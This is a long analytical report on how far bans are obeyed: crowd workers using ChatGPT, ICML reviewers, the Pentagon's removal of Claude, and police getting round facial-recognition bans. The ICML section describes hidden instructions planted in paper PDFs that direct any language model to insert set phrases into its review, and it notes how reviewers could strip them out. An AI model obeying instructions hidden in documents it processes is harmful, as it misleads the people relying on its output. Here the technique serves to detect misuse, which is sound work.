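| None | No pasting | 24.1% | 0.87 | 4.9% |
| Indirect | Ordinary text | 28.5% | 1.03 | 13.2% |
| Indirect | Image | 19.8% | 0.72 | 6.6% |
| Indirect | No pasting | 19.3% | 0.70 | 3.6% |
| Direct | Ordinary text | 24.0% | 0.87 | 3.0% |
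| Direct | Image | 15.9% | 0.58 | 6.6% |
| Direct | No pasting | 15.8% | 0.57 | 9.1% |

Because the workers were assigned to groups at random, the unrestricted group is a good guide to what the others would have done without the order. This is one of the few cases with a trustworthy baseline for measuring how much AI use continued despite the order.

A direct request by itself reduced AI use only from 27.6% to 24.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 80 workers in a group. Averaging over all three versions of the page gives a firmer result, with AI use at 24.4% without a request and 18.6% with a direct one (a residual use of 0.76). The researchers' own analysis also found that the direct request and both changes to the page reduced AI use. The polite, indirect request had no clear effect.

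Combining a direct request with an obstacle worked best, cutting AI use by a little over 40%. The obstacle was weak, since anyone could still type the abstract into ChatGPT by hand. But the workers earned only about £10 an hour for a short task, and a few minutes of typing would have cancelled out much of the time the chatbot saved them.

The request reduced admitted use more than estimated use. With ordinary text, admitted use fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, a drop of 81%, while estimated use fell by only 13%. A survey alone would therefore have made the request look much more effective than the estimates suggest. But the 3.0% represents only two or three people, and the gap is smaller when averaged over the three pages, with admitted use down about 40% and estimated use down 24%. We should still expect admitted use to fall more than actual use, because a rule gives people a reason to lie about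 breaking it.

The researchers also ran a stricter check, looking for workers who had finished impossibly fast or had pasted in leftover text from ChatGPT's web page. They caught 31 people this way, and only 11 of them admitted using ChatGPT.

This weakens the Danish result. If only 11 in 31 of the Danes who used a chatbot despite a ban had admitted it, the true share of users at those workplaces would be about 56%, not 20%, and most of the apparent effect of bans would disappear. The Danes were probably more candid than the crowd workers, because they were answering a statistics office with no connection to their employer, while the crowd workers were answering the people who paid them, minutes after the task. But some concealment is likely, so the Danish figures probably overstate how much bans reduce use.

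The direct request also had a drawback. Workers who received it wrote summaries that kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords, possibly because they became wary of reusing the original wording. The version published in 2025, also called *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, warned that obstacles can make cheating harder to detect. For example, pasted text is a useful clue that a worker has used AI, and blocking pasting removes that clue.

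The experiment is now dated. ChatGPT gained the ability to read images while the researchers were still writing up their results, so a worker today could use a screenshot to get around the page that showed the abstract as an image. Other tools can read whatever is on the screen without any copying. Nobody seems to have repeated the nine-group design with current models. The closest recent evidence is the low rate of AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific. Their figure covers studies of all kinds, many of which are far less tempting to hand to AI than a dull writing task, so it doesn't mean that crowd workers have become more obedient since 2023.

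### Hidden instructions in the ICML papers

Scientists who review each other's papers have more to lose than crowd workers. In 2026 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set a trap for reviewers who had agreed not to use AI.

Some machine-learning researchers rely on AI to review papers, while some authors don't want anyone to put their unpublished work into a chatbot. After two surveys in November 2025, ICML adopted two policies. Policy A banned language models at every stage of reviewing, with an exception for accidental use through tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish their prose, but not to judge the paper or write the review.

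Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either. Reviewers were under some pressure to accept it, because authors who insisted on Policy A had to be willing to follow it when they reviewed.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trap worked. The organisers compiled 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF for any language model to include both phrases in its review. A person reading the PDF wouldn't see the instruction, but a model processing the file usually would. If the review contained both phrases, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model, since the odds of anyone using a particular pair by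 chance were below one in ten billion. Someone also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was commenting on it.

The organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 people under Policy A and deleted them. They removed 51 reviewers because more than half of their reviews had triggered the trap. The heaviest penalty applied to reviewers who were also authors. Submissions to ICML have a designated author who reviews other people's papers in return, and 398 of the 506 had this role. The organisers rejected all 497 of their papers, about 2% of all submissions, without further review, even if the co-authors had broken no rule.

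### Estimating the reviews that escaped

Agarwal and colleagues put the 795 reviews at about 1% of all reviews. That total includes reviews under Policy B, written by reviewers who had never agreed to avoid AI, so 1% is not the rate at which people broke the ban. Calculating that rate requires the number of reviews under Policy A, which the organisers did not publish.

The trap also missed some breaches. Suppose reviewers used AI for 1,000 reviews and the trap caught each with a probability of 0.8. It would catch about 800, and we could recover the original number by dividing 800 by 0.8. The same goes for rates:

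true rate = detected rate ÷ detection probability

The organisers' tests provide one ingredient of the detection probability. Shortly before the submission deadline, most of the models they tried obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But a breach had to pass two other hurdles before anyone could detect it. The reviewer had to give the model the original PDF, as opposed to a few copied paragraphs, and both phrases had to survive any editing. If, purely for illustration, half of the rule-breakers uploaded the PDF, 80% of the models obeyed and half of the resulting reviews kept both phrases, the detection probability would be

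0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

and the 795 detected reviews would point to about 4,000 written with AI.

To turn that into a rate, we also have to guess how many reviews came under Policy A. If 795 is about 1% of all reviews, there were roughly 80,000 in total. The table shows the estimated share of Policy A reviews that involved AI under different assumptions.

| Share of all reviews under Policy A | Detected rate | True rate if detection probability is 0.8 | If it is 0.4 | If it is 0.2 |
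|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (20,000 reviews) | 4.0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% (40,000 reviews) | 2.0% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 75% (60,000 reviews) | 1.3% | 1.7% | 3% | 7% |

The estimates range from under 2% to 20%, and we can't tell from the published figures which is closest. But the true rate can hardly be below 1%. That figure assumes that Policy A covered all of the reviews and that the trap caught every breach, and if either assumption is wrong, the rate is higher. Mistaken accusations wouldn't lower it noticeably, because Agarwal and colleagues calculated a probability of only 0.0001 that the method had wrongly flagged even one review.

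There is no comparable upper limit, because the trap had almost no chance of detecting some violations of Policy A, such as a reviewer asking a chatbot to explain a proof and then writing every word of the review alone. The estimates in the table cover such use only if the detection probability allows for it. If such use was common, a realistic probability could be far below 0.2.

It is also hard to tell whether the reviewers the organisers caught had broken the rule once or habitually. Only about 10% of them had more than half of their reviews flagged, and they averaged 1.6 flagged reviews each. Habitual use could produce similar figures if most of it went undetected. If reviewers each wrote five reviews, used AI for all five, and faced a 0.2 chance of detection each time, about 9% of those with at least one flagged review would have more than half flagged, and those caught would average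 1.5 flagged reviews each. Occasional use with a higher chance of detection could also produce similar figures, so the low share of repeat offenders doesn't show that most of these reviewers usually kept to the rule.

### The reviewers nobody caught

Supporters of the ban can reply that the audit flagged very few of the reviewers under it. If Policy A covered half of the reviews, the organisers found no violation in 98% of the reviews it covered.

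This is a reasonable point about the laziest kind of cheating, in which a reviewer uploads the PDF and submits the AI's output. The trap should have caught most reviewers who did this without knowing about it, so such cheating was probably uncommon. But Agarwal and colleagues say the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and was easy to get round. A clean review could therefore have come from a reviewer who heard about the trap and decided not to risk their own papers, or from one who deleted the hidden text and used AI anyway.

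Even if compliance was high, it came from an unusually willing group. Reviewers who strongly preferred to use AI could choose Policy B, and the organisers didn't override them. An employer who bans a chatbot for the whole office has to get compliance from the kind of people ICML exempted. The conference could also threaten to reject reviewers' own papers, which can mean months of delay for a young researcher. Many employers would hesitate to impose anything as harsh for a first offence.

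We also don't know how much these reviewers would have used AI without the ban, so we can't calculate residual use. The organisers may be able to, because they put hidden instructions in every paper, including those reviewed under Policy B, and reserved the right to assign some of the flexible reviewers to a policy at random. Suppose that among the randomly assigned reviewers, the hidden instructions flagged 2% of reviews under Policy A and 10% under Policy B. Residual use would be 2% divided by 10%, or 0.2. The organisers wouldn't need to know the detection probability, because it would cancel out as long as it was the same in both groups.

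The comparison would probably be imperfect, because people under a ban have more reason to edit out odd phrases, which would make the ban look more effective than it was. Policy B also permitted some uses that could trigger the trap, so the comparison would work better for AI use in general than for reviews written entirely by a model. Even so, it would test a ban better than any survey of office workers, since it would compare similar people under different rules and wouldn't depend on their honesty.

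## Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon and its contractors run the networks on which the military uses AI for classified work, so the Pentagon didn't have to rely on its staff's honesty the way ICML did. Even so, the Pentagon took a little over seven months to remove Claude after President Trump ordered it to on 27 February 2026, missing its own deadline by about five weeks. The order allowed most of Claude's use during those months. The work then went to rival models, as the Pentagon wanted.

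### The dispute and the order

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. Claude's best-known military use was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses intelligence and helps officers choose targets.

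Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out two uses, the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the military should decide, within the law, how to use a weapon or a tool, and that a supplier should have no veto. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree, and it refused the day before.

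In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official who conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because other AI companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses.

Trump announced the order on social media at 3:47 pm on the day of the deadline. He told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", but gave six months to agencies "like the Department of War", his administration's name for the Defense Department. That department was the heaviest user. About an hour later, Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic at once.

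Anthropic could not have cut the Pentagon off, because it has no access to the copies of Claude on military systems. The government did not dispute in court that Anthropic can't alter a model there, shut it down or see what people ask it. In June, Anthropic would take two other models offline in a single evening on the government's orders. Whoever ran the military servers could have switched Claude off just as quickly, on the first evening. The seven months therefore reflect how long the Pentagon took to replace Claude more than how long it took to make people obey.

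### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day. Futurism's *Killer Claude* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude to select targets in Iran within hours of Trump's order. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven, which had Claude built into it, produced coordinates for missile strikes and ranked them by importance.

The ban gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, so its use in these strikes in the Iran war fell under an exemption. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, nonetheless treated it as a sign that the ban wasn't working.

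The exemption is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's reasons for the order. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If he thought that likely, continuing to use Claude in a war would be especially dangerous. Anthropic complained in court that the Pentagon wanted Claude for another six months while forbidding its contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*.

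The Pentagon could answer that removing a tool in the middle of a war was even more dangerous, particularly as it had no substitute ready. On 17 March its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Other parts of the military were quicker. Three days later a Marine Corps colonel told the defence publisher Janes that the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

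### When the clock started

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because an adversary might use the supplier's products to sabotage those systems. News reports date Anthropic's designation from 27 February to 5 March because it happened in stages. Hegseth announced on 27 February that he was ordering the designation. The formal determination is dated 3 March. Anthropic (2026) stated in a court filing that it received notice on 4 March and the determination only on 19 March. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon made the designation public on 5 March.

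Also on 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told all its branches to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. That period ended on 1 September, and the six months in Trump's post ended on 27 August. Most reports put the deadline at the end of August.

### Reasons to wait

Many Claude users at the Pentagon didn't want to lose it. In March, Reuters spoke to staff, former officials and contractors for a report that Air Force Times carried. One contractor called Claude the best model available and complained that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift through huge amounts of data. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to set up automated tasks.

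Others had already stopped using Claude. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some were now using Microsoft Excel to do by hand what Claude had done for them, such as searching large datasets.

In the compliance inequality, F was the loss of a military or civil service career, which was enough to make people obey an order they thought wasteful. But using Claude was still legal for the first six months, before the deadline, so someone who disliked the order could delay at almost no risk.

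Delay also made sense for anyone who expected the order not to last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle within six months. On 4 March, the day after the date on the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The talks failed, but an official who knew about them had good reason to wait before rebuilding software around another model.

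Contractors also had to choose between rebuilding around OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. Palantir had the largest known job. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that many of its prompts and workflows had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as change the model. The military also has to certify a new system before it can run on classified networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, said certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

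Smaller contractors began replacing Claude much sooner. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that within days, ten firms backed by the investor J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. Hegseth had given contractors no grace period, and a start-up that depends on military contracts could lose its business by disobeying. It probably also has far less certified software to rebuild than Palantir does.

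### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the whole federal order on 26 March while she considered the case. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also thought Michael's friendly email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

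The appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the other law, partly because the country was at war. It upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to exclude a supplier whose restrictions might make a model stop working during an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

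The judges disagreed about why the government had acted, but none of them ordered the Pentagon to keep Claude. Lin's injunction expressly left it free to change suppliers. Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported that Michael insisted after her final ruling that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. The litigation therefore had little direct effect on the removal. It may have had an indirect effect, because Lin's injunction in March gave some hope to people waiting for a reversal, and the other court took much of it away two weeks later.

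### The ban in civilian agencies

Outside the Pentagon, agencies acted quickly on Trump's order. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, said the same day that it was suspending all Anthropic models on USAi, a service it provides to other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management also blocked Claude that day. State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week.

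Some agencies moved to drop Claude before they knew what they would lose. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it was still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". But a civilian agency could cope with a few weeks of disruption more easily than a military command at war could.

These details come from messages that the government had to produce in court. The messages are good evidence of what officials ordered, but they include no usage figures, so they can't show how many employees kept using Claude through personal accounts.

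The civilian ban lasted less than four weeks before Lin's injunction suspended it on 26 March. The government complied with the injunction for more than five months without asking for an emergency stay. In September, agencies could still get Claude for $1 per user, and Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that this offer had been extended to 31 October. NASA cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services at about the time of the order, but by April the agency was beginning to use Mythos Preview, according to news reports that Lin cited.

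This was in effect a reversal, though a judge imposed it and Trump never changed his mind. By then, one of Anthropic's partners had already moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model, and the injunction didn't require any agency to return to Claude. There seem to be no public figures on how many agencies did.

According to the same news reports, the National Security Agency was also deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the Pentagon was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model while others were removing an old one.

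### Conflicting accounts of the last weeks

In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September the replacement was late, but officials said it was nearly finished. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), Michael told journalists on 10 September that, by his estimate, about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Palantir's work on Maven had moved "months ago".

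On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article on that report, said the Pentagon had missed its August target because Claude was in so many systems. It put the delay at about two months, though the dates give roughly five weeks. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese article, said several sources had told the BBC that the military was using Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran.

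In a television interview on 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

| Who | When | Had Maven stopped using Claude? | Had the Pentagon stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael | 10 September | Yes, "months ago" | About 90% |
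| The BBC's sources | 5 October | Unclear, but Claude still supported operations against Iran | Not until early October |
| Pentagon officials | 5 October | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Shyam Sankar | 11 October | Yes | Yes |

Michael's account conflicts with that of the BBC's sources. If Maven was the main system for the Iran war and had dropped Claude by the summer, it's odd that Claude was still helping with that war in October. Both accounts could be true if the military was also using Claude in other intelligence systems, or if Michael meant that Palantir had made the new models available in Maven while some older workflows still used Claude. Sankar said that people who build applications choose which model to use, so Claude may have remained an option for a time.

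Or one account may be wrong. Michael had written the memo that justified the designation and had a strong incentive to report quick progress. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and someone who sees Claude on a screen in one office may know little about the rest of the department.

Michael's figure of 90% is also hard to interpret because he didn't say what he was counting. Suppose Claude ran in 50 classified systems and 45 of them had stopped using it by 10 September. If analysts used the other five all day for the Iran war, those five might still handle half of the requests Claude once received. Residual use would then be about 0.5, even though 90% of the systems had switched.

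### How anyone could check

Anyone with an internet connection could see in June that Fable 5 had stopped responding, but nobody outside the government and its contractors can query a classified system to find out which model responds. Anthropic can't tell either, because it can't see what the military asks Claude.

Claude Gov, the military version of Claude, records risk scores for the prompts it receives. Anthropic can't see those scores, but people inside the Pentagon could count the records for each system by day. That would probably show when use stopped, and whether Maven really finished months before the rest. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published any such count. It may have good reasons for secrecy during a war, but it leaves the public with only statements from people with a stake in the matter and from anonymous sources.

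Contractors are harder to check than the Pentagon's own offices. The Pentagon told contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products, but a large firm may not know whether software it bought from another company uses Claude.

Even complete records would leave some doubt about what counts as use. Programmers used Claude Code to build parts of Maven, and those parts may still work well with ChatGPT as the underlying model. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that contained work done with Anthropic's help. The memo of 5 March ordered the removal of Anthropic's products, which presumably doesn't include code that Claude has already written. If the order did cover that code, nobody could be sure they had complied, because it usually looks like any other code.

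The public evidence doesn't show, even to the nearest month, when the Pentagon's main targeting system stopped using Claude. Yet this was a favourable case for verification, because the Pentagon has a chain of command, controls its networks and can end the careers of people who disobey.

### Claude at home

Use of Claude before the deadline was exempt, including its use in the strikes on Iran and most of the slow-rolling that Reuters described. Use in September and early October counts as delay, unless the Pentagon's leaders had quietly granted an extension. They clearly knew Claude was still in use, since Michael discussed it with reporters. No evidence has emerged of a workaround on classified systems, where secret use would be difficult and severely punished.

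The closest thing to a reported workaround comes from an unnamed official who spoke to DefenseScoop, the news site that published Vincent's article. The official pays for Claude privately and said that 20 minutes with it on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems.

The remark doesn't show that the official broke a rule. Trump's order covered agencies' use of Anthropic's products, not private work, and the official didn't say which kind of work was done at home. If it was government business, this would be much like an office worker using a banned chatbot on a phone.

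The remark doesn't show what the Pentagon lost by giving up Claude, either. The official was comparing Claude at home with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for unclassified work, and complained that GenAI.mil couldn't connect to an email inbox or let its users build agents. The dispute with Anthropic had begun in talks about adding Claude to that platform, so Claude was apparently never on it. GenAI.mil might have been almost as frustrating with Claude if it had the same limits. The twelvefold figure is also one person's guess, and METR found that programmers are poor judges of their own gains from AI.

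### Two readings of the same seven months

The government arguably carried out the order late and incompletely. The military used Claude in a war for months after the president had told the government to stop, and staff put off replacing it. The Pentagon missed its deadline and, if the BBC's sources were right, also narrowly missed Michael's later target. A judge suspended the order for civilian agencies within a month.

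The other reading is that the Pentagon removed a deeply embedded tool from its classified systems in about seven months, during a war, even though one contractor had expected certification alone to take 12 to 18 months. A former official told the BBC that such systems are not "plug and play" and that removing Claude would be painful, and it may well have been.

The second reading is closer to the truth about the Pentagon itself, if its October statement was accurate. The six months were part of the order, and a five-week delay is short for a government software project of this size.

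Sankar's claim that there was no operational impact deserves less trust. Palantir sells Maven, so it has a commercial interest in saying that changing models didn't disrupt a war. He may have meant only that no operation failed because it lacked Claude. But staff who went back to Excel in March lost time, and developers lost agents they had spent months making useful. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published the cost of the change or any measurements of its work before and after.

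Claude was much easier to remove because other models could replace it. The Pentagon wanted its staff to switch because OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" principle that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says its contract also forbids domestic mass surveillance and restricts autonomous weapons, though critics consider its terms looser than those Anthropic wanted. Michael also argued that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, whichever company made it.

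The substitutes seem to have improved during the phase-out. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He was not a neutral judge, and in March a contractor had said nearly the opposite about Grok. But both could be right, since the companies released new models in the six months between. In the inequality, s was rising towards v, so staff gave up less by obeying in September than they would have in March.

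None of this reduced the military's reliance on AI. Its use of OpenAI's tools was reportedly growing in the autumn, and by October it was also running open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

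## Bans that bind one agency but not its partners

The Pentagon told both its own staff and its contractors to stop using Claude. A city council that bans facial recognition, however, can usually bind only the city's employees, and police in the next town may still have the software. Officers in several American cities have got round a ban or limit by having someone else run the search. Broadly worded bans didn't stop officers from doing this, though such wording made it harder to defend afterwards. Few cases are known, and the bans may have greatly reduced use, but the records are too poor to show by how much.

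Facial recognition software measures the face in a photograph, often a still from a security camera, and searches a database for the faces most like it. An officer picks a possible match from the results. Police are supposed to treat that match as a lead that needs other evidence.

By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to bar police from using facial recognition, according to trade association figures cited in a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan, 2024). Many of the bans followed the protests of 2020. Councils worried that the software made more mistakes with people of colour. Six of the seven innocent Americans then known to have been arrested after a false match were Black.

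### Asking the police next door

San Francisco passed the first of these bans in 2019. It forbids city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or "any information obtained from" it, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). A San Francisco officer who asks another force to run a photograph through its system and uses the result is therefore breaking the law.

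San Francisco officers asked for such searches at least five times. MacMillan found that two officers had asked a fusion centre, an office where several agencies pool information, for help with robbery, assault and stabbing cases in 2020 and 2021. One of the two also asked the police in Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. The police had to disclose the requests in an annual report on their surveillance technology, and a watchdog group passed the report to the Post. A police spokesman agreed that the requests had broken the ordinance. The city did not penalise the department, and the spokesman wouldn't say whether the department had disciplined the officers.

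Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, alleged that police also used a more deniable method, sending other forces "be on the lookout" fliers with suspects' pictures so that those forces might run a search without being asked. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But in 2020 the regional fusion centre sent San Francisco police a match for a man they then charged with illegally firing a gun. The police said they hadn't requested the match and had identified him by other means.

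Austin's 2020 resolution on facial recognition also covers "information obtained" from the technology, though the city manager can approve exceptions for imminent danger. Police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, subscribed to Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of pictures taken from social media and other websites. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander at least six times to ask for searches. Leander sent results in at least seven other cases, but it isn't clear whether anyone had asked for them. Most of the searches went through one Leander officer, whose name Austin detectives passed around.

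Some of these searches seem to have produced suspects. One Austin officer replied "That's him!" to a set of photographs. The Post got the emails through public records requests and from anonymous sources. Austin's police department said it had never authorised the searches and would investigate them, but MacMillan reported no penalty.

Clearview might have been better placed than the officers to control the sharing of results. It forbids police customers to share their access with other agencies, and in 2023 it began restricting a feature for exporting results. But the Leander officer appears to have pasted the pictures into emails, including after that change.

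### A private camera network in New Orleans

New Orleans restricted facial recognition rather than banning it. Its 2022 ordinance let police use the technology to search for specific suspects in violent crimes, but not as a general "surveillance tool". For each search, officers had to send a still image to a state fusion centre in Baton Rouge, which would report a match only if at least two trained examiners agreed. The police then had to tell the city council about it.

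The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed a much quicker route. From early 2023, Project NOLA, a non-profit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, scanned passers-by with more than 200 facial recognition cameras. When the software found a possible match on Lagarde's list of wanted people, it sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. Project NOLA had no contract with the city and charged it nothing.

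Nobody has published the number of alerts. Project NOLA says its cameras played a role in at least 34 arrests, a figure outsiders can't verify. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges, and the police left all these cases out of their reports to the council. The Post based its account on police and court records, internal emails and Project NOLA's Facebook posts.

The Post began requesting records in February 2025. In April, Police Chief Anne Kirkpatrick told Lagarde to turn off the automatic alerts until she was sure they were lawful, and she later opened a formal review. Officers lost the convenience of the app, but the cameras kept alerting Project NOLA's staff, who told police by phone, text and email where wanted people were. The Post reported no disciplinary action.

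By July the council was considering an ordinance to authorise the live system, according to *Project Dystopia*, an article for a privacy group (Agaro, 2025). Lagarde was still giving information to law enforcement in December, when Michigan Public (2025) carried an interview with him. He said he passed on evidence of a pattern of serious crime, such as how often someone sold drugs and who was armed, rather than suspicions about a neighbour.

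### A fire marshal in New York

The New York Police Department (NYPD) may use facial recognition, but normally only to compare a suspect's picture with its own arrest and parole photographs. Comparing it with other images requires approval from the department's most senior officers. In 2024, detectives were trying to identify a student whom they suspected of throwing an object at another student during a protest at Columbia University. Their own search found no match, and the rule barred them from searching other images without approval.

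On 3 June 2024 a fire marshal emailed a detective saying he had run the police's wanted picture "through our facial". The fire department's facial recognition tool, Clearview, had matched the picture to photographs of a high-school graduation. Two hours later the detective had a name. The marshal also looked up the suspect's driving licence photograph, which the police couldn't have obtained without a court order or subpoena, and detectives used it in the photo line-up they showed the complainant.

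The emails became public because New York requires prosecutors to give the defence the evidence that police hold. Even with that rule, prosecutors learned of the fire department's role only after the defence lawyer prompted them to question the detective. The judge concluded in *The People of the State of New York, v. Zuhdi A* (Morales, 2025) that the search clearly went against NYPD policy. The news site The City then brought the case to wider notice in *NYPD Bypassed Facial Recognition Ban to ID Pro-Palestinian Student Protester* (Maldonado, 2025).

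The dismissal of the case is the nearest thing to a penalty in any of these cities. But Morales dismissed it because prosecutors took 187 days to be ready for trial when they were allowed 183, partly because they had failed to obtain the fire department's records. If they had handed over everything promptly, the forbidden search might have carried no penalty.

Only one search through the fire department is known, though the marshal invited the detective to "reach out again". The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter to the city's inspector general for the police, described a possible second route inside the NYPD. In a public lewdness case, the unit responsible for facial recognition found no match, but an intelligence unit supplied one within hours. Legal Aid, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer, suspects that the intelligence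 unit sometimes searches a regional drug task force's photographs, but doesn't know whether it did so in this case.

The match led police to arrest Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says they were looking for a man who was 5 feet 6. They held him for two days, and the case was later dropped, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

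The inspector general reported on 17 November 2026 that the NYPD largely complies with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology but has gaps in its training, oversight and record keeping on facial recognition. The department said it was reviewing the findings.

### How much the bans reduced use

None of the investigations measured residual use, because nobody knows how many searches police would have run without the rules. San Francisco's can be roughly estimated from New York's search rate. The NYPD ran more than 22,000 searches from 2016 to 2019, or about 5,500 a year, according to Ban the Scan's campaign website, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. San Francisco has about a tenth of New York's population, so at the same rate per person its police would have run about 1,100 searches in 2020 and 2021 combined. Five known requests would make residual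 use less than 0.005. If officers had made twenty times as many requests as they admitted, it would still be only 0.09.

But San Francisco's police might never have searched as often as New York's. If they would have run only 100 searches in those two years without the ban, then 100 hidden requests would mean it hadn't reduced searches at all. Hidden requests are plausible because police seldom mention facial recognition in their reports, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it. Still, an officer who has to find a willing colleague in another force will probably search less often than one who has the software. The San Francisco and Austin bans likely cut use substantially.

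Biometric Update's *NYPD not true blue when it comes to facial recognition transparency* reported that the NYPD had itself run about 11,000 searches on Clearview, many of them by officers outside the facial recognition team. By comparison, there is one known search through the fire department. It came to light only because a defence lawyer asked the right question, so there may well be others.

Blake (September 2026) reported in *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present* that Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, although it still figures in court cases that began before their ban. Old cases ordinarily take time to clear, so this is not a sign that officers are evading the ban.

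### The case for the police

Officials in New Orleans argued that taking information from Project NOLA wasn't using facial recognition. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared Lagarde to a resident who looks out of her window and reports a crime. The police didn't own the cameras, and they couldn't search for people or add them to the list themselves.

That description fits the calls Lagarde made unprompted, but police often contacted him first. In one case, a detective investigating a snatched phone sent him still pictures of the suspect. Lagarde's software suggested a name, and after police got a warrant, he added the man to his watch list. A few days later the cameras spotted the man and police arrested him. A police sergeant said the detective had asked only for videos of the suspect, not for his location. Even so, Lagarde's system differs from a resident watching at her window,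 who couldn't recognise 30,000 suspected criminals on sight.

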